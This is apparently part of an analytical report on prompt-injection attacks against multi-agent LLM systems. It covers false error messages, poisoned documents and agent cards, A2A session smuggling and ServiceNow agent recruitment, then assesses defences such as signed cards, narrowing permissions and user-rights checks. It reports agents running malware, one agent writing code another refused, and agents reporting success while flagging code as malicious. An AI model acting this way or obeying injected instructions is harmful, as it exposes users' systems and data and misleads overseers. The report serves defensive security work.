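| GPT-4o | 0% | 58–73% | 62% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 88–100% | 43% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 73–88% | Did not work | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 33–60% | Did not work | 2% |

Each web-page rate for a single set-up comes from 60 trials. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but ran it in more than half of the trials with the hostile page. The two Gemini models rarely refused direct requests. With MetaGPT, they ran the code less often after reading the page than they did on average when asked directly, so the effect depends heavily on the framework.

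The success rate also depended on how the attack was delivered. Attacks from a malicious file already on the user's computer succeeded in 58% to 77% of trials on AutoGen and Crew AI, but only 3% on MetaGPT. When the researchers put the false error and the code on a single web page, the rate on AutoGen fell to about 20%.

Older prompt injections, which tell a model outright to abandon its task, almost never worked in these tests. Triedman and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the content that agents produce from their status reports, such as an error or a note that a step is complete. The coordinator uses status reports to choose the next agent, so when a helper passes on a false error from a hostile file, the coordinator treats it as real and looks for a way round it. A coordinator that could not adapt to errors would fail at many ordinary tasks.

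A refusal by one agent did not always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the coordinator, which told it to go ahead.

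### The same command from a user, a document and a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting a model to install malware. In the first, the user typed the request. In the second, the researchers hid the request in a document that the agent looked up while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it.

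Of 18 models, 17 (94.4%) ran the malware when the user asked, 15 (83.3%) when the command was in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Llama 4 refused the command from the user and from the document but ran it when another agent sent it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it only when it was in a document. In every successful attack through a document or another agent, the user received a correct answer to the original question and saw no sign of the attack.

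The 100% figure is easy to misread because the researchers counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. They used six versions of the malicious request and ran each up to three times, so a model that refused 17 times out of 18 would have counted the same as one that never refused. The comparison also depends on few models, since only one resisted the user and three resisted the document.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people, but their experiment changed more than the sender. The versions from the user and the document included pressure, such as orders to ignore earlier knowledge or to act without asking for confirmation. The second agent received only the command, and it was set up to carry out whatever the first agent sent. A cleaner test would give the same agent identical text and change only the label identifying the sender. The experiment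 does show that an agent set up to obey another agent provides little extra protection, which matters because many products work this way.

### Why a peer's message gets through

A model judges a request largely by its wording and context, and both can change when one agent passes the request to another. When an agent summarises a hostile message as a work order, the summary may leave out the pressuring language that made the message look suspicious. The receiving agent also has little to compare the order with, because it may never see the user's question. An agent that maintains computers normally downloads and runs programs, so an order to do so may look routine.

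Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that models are less cautious with requests from other agents because developers designed the models' safety mechanisms mainly for conversations with people. Triedman and colleagues describe helper agents as confused deputies, whose reports make an attacker's request look like the output of a trusted agent. Training models to be more suspicious would address the lack of caution that Lupinacci and colleagues describe, but it would not restore information that an earlier agent had removed.

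A deceived agent can also pass the hostile instruction to others through its normal messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an experiment in which one altered image, given to a single agent, spread to more than a million others. The attacker needed no access to the channels between agents. Few products connect nearly that many agents so openly, so the experiment is better evidence of how fast an attack can spread than of present danger.

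### Weaknesses in products and protocols

In October 2025 Unit 42 described an attack it called agent session smuggling, in which a hostile remote agent misuses an ongoing A2A conversation. A2A lets a remote agent pause a task any number of times to ask the client for more information. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) explains that the hostile agent uses the conversation to insert hidden instructions for the client's agent. The user may see only the original question and the final answer. The client chose the remote agent and logged in to it correctly, so stricter logins would not help.

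The instructions can arrive even earlier, in the card that a client's model reads to decide which agent should do the work. *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), from Keysight, a company that sells testing equipment, describes a hostile agent that hides instructions in its card. The card can mislead the model in the same way as a poisoned MCP tool description if the client places the card's text directly in the model's input.

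AppOmni found a related problem inside a single company's software. ServiceNow sells a platform that businesses use to manage internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can discover and call on one another, and ServiceNow groups them into teams by default. An attacker can plant text that causes the agent reading it to recruit others. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, a low-privileged agent can recruit a more privileged one to extract data. The attack worked even with protection features switched on.

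Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research on business software, told The Hacker News (*ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked*, 2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. Customers therefore have to find and change the settings rather than wait for an ordinary fix. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a product that monitors such agents, but its main recommendations don't require the product.

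All of this work consists of demonstrations and analysis by researchers. Triedman and colleagues attacked no live services, and Lupinacci and colleagues used their own virtual machines. Unit 42, Keysight and AppOmni described weaknesses that their own staff had found. The work is good evidence that such attacks are possible, but it doesn't establish whether criminals have used them. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials during the Hugging Face intrusion, but they were the attackers, not the victims of a deceptive message. A real case might leave only legitimate-looking log entries, as in the shop example.

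### Signed agent cards

Signatures matter for agent cards because clients use the cards to find out where to send requests. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, warns that someone who substitutes a false card could direct the client to another machine or remove a login requirement. Developers using AG2 have to turn on signing by the server and checking by the client separately, and a signed card does not protect a client that never checks the signature.

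The client also needs a trustworthy source for the key. If it accepts whatever key a card points to, a forger can sign a false card that points to their own key. Lotfi and colleagues recommend that clients use only keys from sources their operators have configured.

*We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that a genuine signature does not prove that a card's claims are true or safe. The agents in the Keysight and Unit 42 attacks could therefore have signed their cards correctly. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party vouch for an agent's skills before a client sends it sensitive work. This would make false advertising harder, but they acknowledge that it would not guarantee how the agent behaves afterwards.

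### Permissions that shrink with each handover

Suppose the invented shop's support agent hands refunds to a second agent and delivery questions to a courier company's agent. If it gives both agents its own token, the courier's agent can look up orders and issue refunds. If permissions instead shrink at each handoff, the refund agent can refund only one order, up to its price, and the courier's agent can read only one delivery address. Neither can pass on more permissions than it received. If the courier's agent were hostile, it would learn only that address, which it needed anyway.

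*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on permissions in a workflow with a fixed number of handovers. It concludes that the results support explicitly reducing authority at each step and letting each recipient verify where the request began.

In a small test of narrower access, Lupinacci and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for checking network connections, instead of full access to a terminal. When the malicious command came from another agent, none of the three ran it, because the receiving agent took the network address it needed and ignored the rest. Attacks through a user or a document still succeeded on all three. So did the attack from another agent when the tool was a file-search program that can also run commands. Developers therefore can't judge how much access a tool gives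 from its name, and need to check everything the underlying program can do.

An agent that can only check network connections is less useful than one with a terminal, but the researchers measured only attacks in this test, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks a moderate restriction would prevent. A coordinator also has to predict what each helper will need. If it grants too little, the helper asks for more, and under A2A the user may receive a request for access without any reliable sign of which agent made it.

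### Checking the original user's rights

Narrowing permissions at each handoff works only if every agent passes on no more access than necessary. The service that holds the data can also check whether the user who started the work is allowed to do what the last agent requests. This prevents a user who can't read salary records from getting them through an agent that can.

To make this check, the service needs reliable proof of who the user is. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the user and every agent in the chain. Each credential would work only at its intended service and only for the agent that received it, so an agent in the middle could not reuse it. The team tested the idea with formal models, which are mathematical descriptions that a program checks for violations of a rule. In the models, the attack was possible under A2A's existing protections but not after the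 researchers added the token. This supports the design, though software that implements it may still contain mistakes.

Developers may be able to rely mostly on existing standards. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, applies OAuth and workload identity to agents instead of defining a new protocol. But the A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* leaves the receiving server to decide whether to allow each request, so two companies could follow A2A correctly and apply very different rules.

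Even a perfect check confirms only what the user is allowed to do, not what they wanted. If an administrator's agent reads a planted instruction, the administrator's rights will probably cover the harmful action. In a case like ServiceNow's, the check would help most when the person who started the chain had few rights. A permission limited to one task, as AGNTCY proposes, matches the user's intention more closely, because an administrator who asked for a summary would not have approved an export of customer records.

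### Treating every message as untrusted

A cautious agent would treat another agent's message as information, even if it contains instructions. This is difficult in practice because agents exist partly to carry out each other's requests. Lupinacci and colleagues cite earlier work that labelled agents' messages to distinguish them from the user's and found that the labels were not enough on their own. A label also doesn't help much if the model has no rule for which requests in a labelled message it may carry out.

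Consulting the agents in a fixed order did not help either. One of the AutoGen set-ups does this, so a false error cannot redirect the work to a different agent. The code-running agent still got its turn, and the attack from the hostile web page succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. Leaving out the code-running agent would have stopped this particular attack, but the system could not then have done any task that needs code.

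Triedman and colleagues did not test defences against their attack, but they warned that existing ones might interfere with the adaptive behaviour that complex tasks require. Any test should therefore measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. AppOmni advises ServiceNow customers to have humans supervise agents' actions, turn off the settings that let agents act unsupervised, and keep agents with different duties apart. None of these measures relies on the model's judgement, but human supervision has the same drawbacks as the confirmation prompts in MCP hosts.

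### How far older results apply

Triedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and the newest models Lupinacci and colleagues tested date from July 2025. Their percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for the models of late 2026. A newer model may well recognise a false error message that deceived GPT-4o.

However, a model's refusals of harmful requests from users are weak evidence that it will resist this kind of attack, as the GPT-4o results show. Greater ability may even help an attacker. In a Crew AI test where the attack used a local file to steal data, it succeeded in 37% of trials with GPT-4o as coordinator and 23% with the weaker GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o ran the helpers in both cases. Triedman and colleagues suggest that a stronger coordinator completes long attacks more reliably. This is a single comparison between two old models, so newer models need their own tests.

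A better model would not close the gaps in A2A, because it cannot recover a user identity that the protocol never sent or tell from a valid signature whether the card's owner is honest. Developers can measure the weaknesses that do depend on the model by sending an identically worded, harmless marker command to their own systems from a user, a document and another agent, and repeating the test whenever they change the model.
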